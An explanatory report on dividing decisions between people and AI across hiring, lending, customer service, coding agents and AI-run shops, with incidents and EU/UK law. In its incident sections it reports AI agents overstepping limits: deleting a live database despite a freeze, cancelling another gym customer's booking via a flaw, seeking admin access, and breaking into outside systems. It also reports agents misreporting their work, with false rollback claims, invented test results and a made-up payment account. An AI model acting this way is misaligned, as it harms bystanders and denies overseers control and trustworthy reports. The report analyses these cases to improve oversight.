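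Discretion was not assigned at random, so some doubt remains about its effect. The results support limiting exceptions but can't show how strict the limit should be, because none of the firms required managers to follow the test. They also measure only harm to the employer, and leave out applicants who were never hired because the test wrongly rated them red.

### AI interviews and human offers

A firm can also divide hiring by stage, so that AI gathers information and people decide. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a test of this with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants that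 it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a person. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. Applicants in the AI group were 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. The 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* by Jabarian and Henkel adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

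The AI interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more information relevant to hiring. Handing the interviews to AI also changed how recruiters made the hiring decisions that followed. They scored AI-led interviews higher than their own, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones, but put less weight on those scores and more on the language test.

This is strong evidence that AI can conduct interviews for jobs like these, although 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI and 7 per cent of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters decided who got an offer in every group, so the experiment does not show whether that decision should be left to people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.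 PSG had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid position there as Chief AI Economist after the study ended.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately gave to about 1,000 interviews with applicants for technology jobs in the United States. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior it was. The share of women was also over ten percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI scores. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended too much on the applicant's first answer.

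However, most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. Applicants with high scores may have found work partly because other employers' software also scored them highly, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. Applicants' later job performance would be a better test of the tool than whether they were hired.

### Loan officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and gave authority over its lending decisions back to people. From 2021 to mid-2023 an AI system made all of these decisions. Then a legal cap on interest rates prevented the company from charging risky borrowers enough, and the system refused so many applicants that the business stopped growing as planned. The company hired loan officers, who now see the system's recommendation, talk to the applicant for about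 half an hour and make the decision.

The officers often overrode the AI system, which had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans they approved in 2024. They also made larger and longer loans than it recommended, at an average interest rate of 14.5 per cent instead of 18.2 per cent.

Chen and colleagues estimated that the officers' changes to the AI's loan terms reduced profit by an average of 0.5 per cent of the sum lent. The officers' terms did better than the AI's on 52 per cent of loans, but their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained. Limiting how far an officer may depart from the recommended amount might therefore prevent much of the loss without affecting most decisions.

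For this estimate, Chen and colleagues calculated the AI system's hypothetical profit from the amount and interest rate it suggests for each loan, even those it recommends refusing. They assumed that borrowers would have repaid in the same proportion. The figure therefore mostly shows whether the officers or the system set more profitable terms. It doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused the loans the system advised against, or how many good applicants the officers turned away. Some of the lost profit also probably went to borrowers as lower interest, which is hardly a harm unless they borrowed more than they could afford.

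The study is more informative about when officers help. Officers added more value when their notes recorded facts that were hard to enter in a database, such as a son's promise to help with the interest payments. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, were behind their colleagues on approvals or were deciding late on a Friday, when weekly targets fell due. Complex applications and tiredness also made their decisions worse. In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. Most of the harmful effects of connections and targets then shrank, but complexity and tiredness did more harm than before, perhaps because the new policy required more thought.

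People did better in another experiment with loan officers. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied whether officers could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that officers who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but chose their disagreements better. They noticed when the reasons contradicted each other, and corrected a fairly small number of errors. Officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone, although too much disagreement made decisions worse. Together they refused fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones.

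Discretion also helped in an earlier randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, which suppliers extend to business customers. Half of the lenders got more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, these lenders reduced credit risk more than the others, especially for private clients without social media accounts. The machine presumably had less information about those clients, which may explain the contrast with the hiring managers, who were choosing among applicants for a simple, uniform job for which the test made fairly good predictions.

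*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) proposes another reason to keep human underwriters. They could act as a safeguard if an unexpected shock causes a model trained on past data to fail. Average results from ordinary years would not show this benefit. Some banks already leave certain judgements to people. Accounting advisers interviewed for Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) said that banks use AI to update credit scores and property values, but typically not to decide how much to set aside for bad loans.

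### Taking over from an AI agent

Customer service staff often supervise an AI agent and take over when it fails. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent on standard requests while still handling other chats themselves. The remaining workers handled all chats without the agent. A monitoring algorithm alerted the supervisor when the agent couldn't handle a request or the customer seemed frustrated, and supervisors could also step in without an alert.

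On the standard requests, chats became 17 per cent shorter and customers were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers with other requests rated the supervising workers slightly higher, apparently because the workers could give them more attention.

The table compares chats that began with the agent with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

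| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: problem beyond the agent | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert: frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

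Having workers take over customer chats from AI worked well for technical problems, though it took some time. It worked badly once customers were frustrated. Workers then replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought the conversation was beyond saving. Alerts about frustrated customers also tended to come late in the chat. Ratings fell less when workers stepped in early on their own initiative. A firm that relies on takeover should therefore measure how early it happens as well as how often.

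Part of the difference probably comes from how the chats were compared. An algorithm had flagged every chat in the second row as going badly, while the matched human chats would have included many calm customers. The researchers matched the chats on twelve characteristics, but could not match them on anger that arose during the conversation. The overall drop in ratings doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups of workers. The agent also dates from 2024, when it could finish only about a third of these simple chats alone, so a current system might need far fewer takeovers.

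### How users of coding agents divide the work

Programmers have more experience with AI agents than most other workers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 study by Anthropic, in which software work accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface. In Claude Code, which the study also covered, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

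These two changes fit together if users move with experience from approving each step (a human in the loop) to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong (a human on the loop). Beginners who approve each step have little reason to interrupt. But the figures don't show that experience caused the change, since people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges, in the text The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting to match their preferences.

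A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each session, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

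Users seem to take approving a plan more seriously than approving a single action. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these permission requests.

If people approve plans and leave the details to AI, serious damage can still come from the details of a good plan. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped it. A person who had approved the plan would have had no reason to object until that step. The rejection rates give some support to this division of decisions, since people clearly read the plans, but a rejection does not necessarily prevent harm, because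 a user may have changed their mind or prefer another design.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under auto mode, the automated check that blocked most of the dangerous commands in its trial with 1,053 testers. The comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

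Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Those percentages cover only the sessions that the safety system flagged, so they do not measure the overall risk of using either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 50 in each involved serious harm. If the system flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be about 6.3 per cent for manual mode and 2.4 per cent for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode.

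Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Developers working on live databases may have kept manual approval because they had more to lose, and their sessions would then have contained more serious harm whichever mode they used. Cautious people may also have chosen manual approval and given the agent safer work, which would create the opposite bias. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and companies with sensitive systems may be less likely to agree.

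Grading by a model could also make auto mode look safer than it is, because the model may overlook the same kinds of harm as the automated check and so miss the harm that the check let through. Human experts could instead grade a random sample without knowing which mode each session used. Randomly choosing which users get auto mode, and then counting harm in all their sessions, would address the other problems. The trial with testers avoids most of these problems and also suggests that auto mode is safer than routine clicking, so that conclusion is probably right, though the flagged sessions add little evidence for it.

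### What workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that they do on computers. To describe how much a person should be involved, they devised the Human Agency Scale, on which a higher number means more human involvement:

- H1: the AI agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: it needs a little human input to do its best work.
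- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot work without continuous human involvement.

Workers broadly favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly chose H5. In addition, 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement each task required. Workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary for about 48 per cent of tasks, and the two groups agreed on only 27 per cent.

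The survey dates from early 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since, so the experts' ratings are probably out of date. Workers' wishes may have changed less. Developers Microsoft surveyed for a 2026 study were still reluctant to let AI act for them on work they felt accountable for.

Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of involvement they wanted, but the question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who chose H3 was therefore also making a prediction about performance. By the scale's definition, H3 requires complementarity, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI do not achieve it on average.

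### Preferences as evidence about harm

People can be wrong about how well AI will do, even in their own profession. Before the interview experiment in the Philippines, most of the recruiters surveyed expected AI to do worse than people or no better. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60 per cent expected lower-quality interviews and about half expected the people hired after AI interviews to be less likely to stay. In the experiment, those people were more likely to stay.

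Preferences also reflect workers' own interests. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of work. The correlations were weak, so self-interest explains only a small part of the answers. A firm or a legislator may want to respect these legitimate reasons, but they aren't evidence of whether a refused borrower would be better off with a human decision. Among workers who expressed worries about AI, the most common worry was that it would be unreliable. Someone who does a task every day may know about failures that nobody has recorded, so a firm should treat such worries as suggestions for what to test.

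The people affected by the decisions also have preferences, which can differ from the workers'. When applicants in the Philippines could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI interviewer. Applicants interviewed by AI were also less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3 per cent compared with 6.0 per cent). Taobao's customers gave much lower ratings when the agent finished a chat alone, but they were no more likely to return with the same problem, so their dissatisfaction was a poor guide to whether the agent had solved it.

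Dislike of an AI system can do harm if it drives people away. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, some applicants had to record their answers on a website without speaking to anyone. This requirement cut the share who continued with their application by about 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Employers lost these applicants before a recruiter or an AI system could judge them. Many who gave up were among the best qualified, and women were more likely to give up than men.

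## Trials and incidents in which AI systems made the decisions

The recruiters and loan officers in those records made the final decisions, and Taobao's workers could take over from the agent at any point. Some organisations have let an AI system make a series of business decisions and act on them. A few ran trials and recorded what went wrong. Others learned only afterwards that an AI system had used a power nobody meant it to have.

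### An AI system runs a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying, and its customers were Anthropic's staff. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop where an AI agent chose what to sell, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on the office chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could change prices, offer discounts and give items away without anyone's approval. People did the physical work, for which Andon Labs charged the shop by the hour. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the agent's emails never reached an outside supplier.

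The shop lost money, and the steepest fall in its value came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others then wanted them too. The agent quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discount codes and free goods. One of them pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99 per cent of customers were staff. The agent announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online.

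For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode.

Software limits could have stopped the most costly of these mistakes without involving a person. A checkout that rejects any price below cost would have blocked the cube sales, and a fixed payment link would have prevented the mistake with the false account. Requests for special treatment are harder to handle with fixed limits, because a good shopkeeper sometimes grants them. Anthropic suspects that the model gave in so easily because its training had made it too eager to help. Many of the customers were also trying to make the agent misbehave for fun. Ordinary customers would do this less often,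 but a fraudster might try harder.

### Procedures, a purchasing check and an AI manager

Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). The agent now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had opened more shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools during the same period, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

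Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that required the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. It could also now see what each item in stock had cost, and could collect a customer's payment before ordering.

Anthropic gave the agent no means of paying suppliers, so that it would have to go through a person for every purchase. Other firms could easily copy this arrangement, which works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

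Anthropic also tried an AI manager, a second agent with the title of chief executive that set sales targets and ruled on the first agent's financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which, unlike discounts, cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of the manager. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other. A firm that wants one AI system to supervise another should at least test whether the two make different mistakes.

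The agents were weakest where a decision had legal consequences. An engineer suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price differed. US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them so. The shop agent also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security guard for 10 dollars an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down when a colleague objected.

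In both cases, the safeguard was a well-informed person who happened to be reading the chat. Hiring people and signing contracts are easy to name in advance, so Anthropic could have reserved those decisions for a particular employee. This partly supports the proposal to divide decisions beforehand, at least for decisions that are rare and easy to recognise.

### Newer trials and newer models

The models in both phases are now out of date. By 2026 Andon Labs had moved on to a café, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*. Its agents hire staff and manage supplies, and a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. This is far more authority than Claudius had, since trying to hire a guard counted as a failure in the earlier trial. But the description comes from the company that built the system, and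 the café could stay open even if people were correcting many of the agents' decisions. Its profits, errors and number of human corrections would be better evidence of how well current models manage a business.

A fair trial would also need a person doing the same job. Andon Labs included one in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which AI models run a vending business. The human result was 844 dollars, according to IntuitionLabs. The best models of 2025 earned more on average, but their results varied widely between runs. The average can mislead an owner with a single shop, who cannot make up for a disastrous run with several good ones.

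More capable models also create new risks. In summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Information Age reported that a set-up mistake had given Meta's model internet access. Claudius lost money because its customers could talk it into almost anything. A more capable agent may make fewer bad sales but be better at getting around its owner's limits.

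### Agents that buy from other agents

Customers may soon send AI agents to shop for them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. In the larger version, AI agents acted for 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes at a Mexican restaurant, and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid, all without a person's approval.

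A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The customer then gained the value of the order, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If the purchase missed any requirement, the customer lost the price paid. For example, a meal that costs 20 dollars on average is worth 40 to the customer. A customer who requires outdoor seating gains 22 dollars by buying the meal for 18 at a restaurant that has it. If the customer instead pays 15 dollars at a restaurant without outdoor seating, they lose 15, which is worse than buying nothing.

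When the leading commercial models ran their own searches, they did better than picking at random among businesses with the right menu, and better than picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extras. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave them the three best matches.

Bansal and colleagues found that the agents chose worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

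Favoring the first offer hurts customers who get a poor deal and good businesses that reply slowly. A company could forbid its purchasing agent to pay until it has, say, five complete offers, and let ordinary software rank them by price. The AI would still make the purchase, but it could no longer accept the first offer without waiting for others. The company could also test for the bias by showing the agent the same offers in a different order, and should repeat the test whenever it changes models. The simulation compared the agents with fixed rules, so it does not show whether human shoppers would have chosen better.

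### Evidence from incidents

Incidents usually become public because something went wrong, and nobody counts the occasions when nothing did. Suppose the press reports ten cases in a year in which AI agents deleted a company's data. That is one deletion per 10,000 sessions if agents handled such data in 100,000 sessions, but one per ten million if they handled it in 100 million. The press reports would not show which rate is right, and they would leave out any deletions that firms kept quiet. They also would not show how people alone would have done, because data that employees delete by mistake is rarely news.

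A single case can still show how the harm happened and whether a particular safeguard would have prevented it. Three ways human control can fail are worth separating because they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

| Failure | What the firm's records might show | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the task of deciding | No employee's name beside the decision | A named person, or a hard limit in the software |
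| A person approved without checking | Very short reviews and almost no refusals | Fewer cases per reviewer, and planted errors |
| A person lacked the information or power to object | Missing facts, or objections that changed nothing | Independent information, and software that obeys a refusal |

No employee checked the Air Canada chatbot's answers before customers saw them, and a wrong answer about a refund led to a ruling against the airline. In Anthropic's trial, testers approved most of the dangerous commands without checking them. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital were present but lacked the information to act in time. In 2012, they took about 45 minutes to stop faulty software that lost the firm more than 400 million dollars.

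Adding reviewers is useful only against some of these failures. It does nothing for a supervisor whose refusal the software ignores.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent could write and run code by itself and could change the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

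Lemkin had formal authority over the database. According to SFist (2025), there was a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin lacked the power to stop it because the freeze was only an instruction, which the software evidently did not enforce.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state, was impossible. It also produced fake data and invented test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The Stack pointed out that Replit's user instructions described a rollback that covered databases, but Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin later tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

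The lasting harm therefore seems to have been small, although a user who trusted the agent could have given up the data for good. News reports emphasized messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Those messages are poor evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation. Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's own posts.

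Requiring approval for every command would have helped only if the software had waited for Lemkin's answer and he had noticed the dangerous command among the harmless ones. Letting the agent work on a copy, with only Lemkin able to change the live database, would have been safer. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company's fixes included separate databases and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Lemkin's experience is also a reason to let supervisors check what has happened without asking the agent.

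### A place in a gym class

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an AI agent to book morning gym classes. The agent used OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars, email and payment services. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Information Age reports that the agent got around the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software had a security flaw that let one customer cancel another's place, and the agent used it to remove the person at the top of the list. Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

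Nobody was assigned to decide whether to remove that customer. Andrew set the goal and read the result, and the gym's software accepted the cancellation without involving staff. The harm was minor, but it fell on someone who had no part in the arrangement and may never have learned why it happened.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises on cyber security, responded the next day. ASD (2026) recommends having a human approve an agent's actions, especially where they may affect other users. Whether this would have helped depends on the wording of the approval request. Andrew would probably have approved "move up the waiting list", since he had just asked about it, but "cancel another customer's place" might have made him stop. Even then, the other customer's protection would have depended on Andrew, who stood to gain from the cancellation.

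The gym was better placed to prevent the harm, because its software could have blocked customers from cancelling other people's bookings. A business can decide what its own AI may do. It can't do that for its customers' agents, but limits in its own systems apply to all of them. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually refuse to do this kind of thing. If so, such cases may become rarer, but a gym does not choose which model its customers use.

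The story warrants caution. Many readers doubted it because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. Neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment when Engadget published *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. ASD's advice cites the ABC report and mentions no investigation of its own.

### A disputed claims tool

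In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, the two sides disagree about whether an AI system made the decisions. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict for patients who need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two deceased members sued. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that they allege the company used the program to wrongly refuse care.

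UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, said the tool is not used to make coverage decisions but to guide care providers and families on what help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company says coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

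UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' legal claims but let them pursue two based on the insurance contract, including one about whether the company had kept that promise. So an insurer can commit itself by contract to dividing decisions between people and AI, even where no law requires it.

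According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set a goal for clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. If the report is right and managers enforced the goal, the staff had very little real authority over the length of a stay, even though it was formally their decision.

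The evidence of harm is also disputed. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and its program, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and policies as well as from the program. A higher denial rate also does not show that the extra denials were wrong.

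The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit allege that more than 90 per cent of denials were reversed when patients appealed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). Social media posts claimed that the AI system had a 90 per cent error rate, a claim that Potter (2026) traces to the same lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine of them win, the reversal rate is 90 per cent, but nobody has re-examined the other 990 denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, or many with equally strong cases may be too ill to try.

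The right remedy depends on what happened inside the company. If the program in effect decided to refuse claims, having doctors decide instead would change a great deal. If doctors signed refusals without reading the files, they would need more time and someone to check their work. If a target kept staff from departing from the projection, the company would have to drop the target. If UnitedHealth's account is correct, people already made the decisions, so a rule requiring this would change nothing.

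Internal documents may settle whether UnitedHealth's nH Predict program makes coverage decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and of how its internal AI review board oversaw the program. It may withhold the program's source code, rules and data. The court did not rule on whether the program makes coverage decisions, leaving that for later in the case.

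In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence late in the case. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the dispute concerns one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages, the amount that members overpaid for their plans because of the alleged misconduct. By this measure, members could have lost money even if nobody refused them care. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

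## Laws that require a human decision or review

UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that people would decide claims, so the company had a contractual duty to involve them. Many other businesses have a similar duty under a statute. Some statutes require a person to be involved before a decision takes effect, while others let an AI system decide but give the people affected a right to human review on request. Statutes also differ in how large the person's role must be, and a few words can determine whether a loan officer with nine minutes per file satisfies the law.

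### Decisions based solely on automation

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A business may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. A business that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

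If a law covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a lender can simply have an officer sign every refusal and argue that a person decided. The researcher Ben Wagner named this practice "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules for purely automated decisions do not apply once people rubber-stamp the decisions, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. In effect, the EU court looked at who had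 real authority over the decision, regardless of who had the formal right to make it.

Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, read the ruling as an outright prohibition on fully automated decisions. On this reading, a lender must comply from the start, even if no applicant objects. The ruling gives no figure for "strongly". It probably covers a bank that refuses 95 per cent of low scorers, but it is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 60 per cent.

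In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff in Kraków had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. A business that relies on human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore need records of what its reviewers did.

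### Meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later rewrote Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". To judge this, a business must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling (using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics). A loan officer who accepts every score the software gives would probably not count as meaningful involvement, even if they sign each file.

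Failing it now has milder consequences, though. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a law or consent before it fully automates most decisions. Firms therefore have less reason to pass off an automated decision as a human one, which the Act also makes harder. The lender must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person intervene if they want that. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

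Whether this leaves applicants worse off depends on how many ask for a review. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 40 people in a year and its reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong refusals they see. If one in ten of the 40 asks for a review, the lender corrects two or three refusals, and if half ask, it corrects 12. Reviewing every refusal would correct 24 at the same rate, but the reviewers would also have to read all the justified refusals and might grow less careful.

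### Effective oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

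Article 26 covers the deployer, the business that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A lender could let the system decide while an officer watches and still comply with Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to loan refusals. The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, generally requiring at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

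Mozzarelli and Schneider object that Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats AI as a product whose output someone checks for danger, and neglects how people and AI reach decisions together. They add that the deployer can monitor the system only within limits set by the manufacturer's design and instructions. The European Parliament had proposed a general principle that AI should not decide alone, but the final act left it out. Their criticism goes a little too far, because Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system's capacities and monitor its operation. But they identify a real gap, since a manufacturer can provide an override button and a good manual without knowing whether loan officers will notice when the system wrongly refuses a loan. The act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

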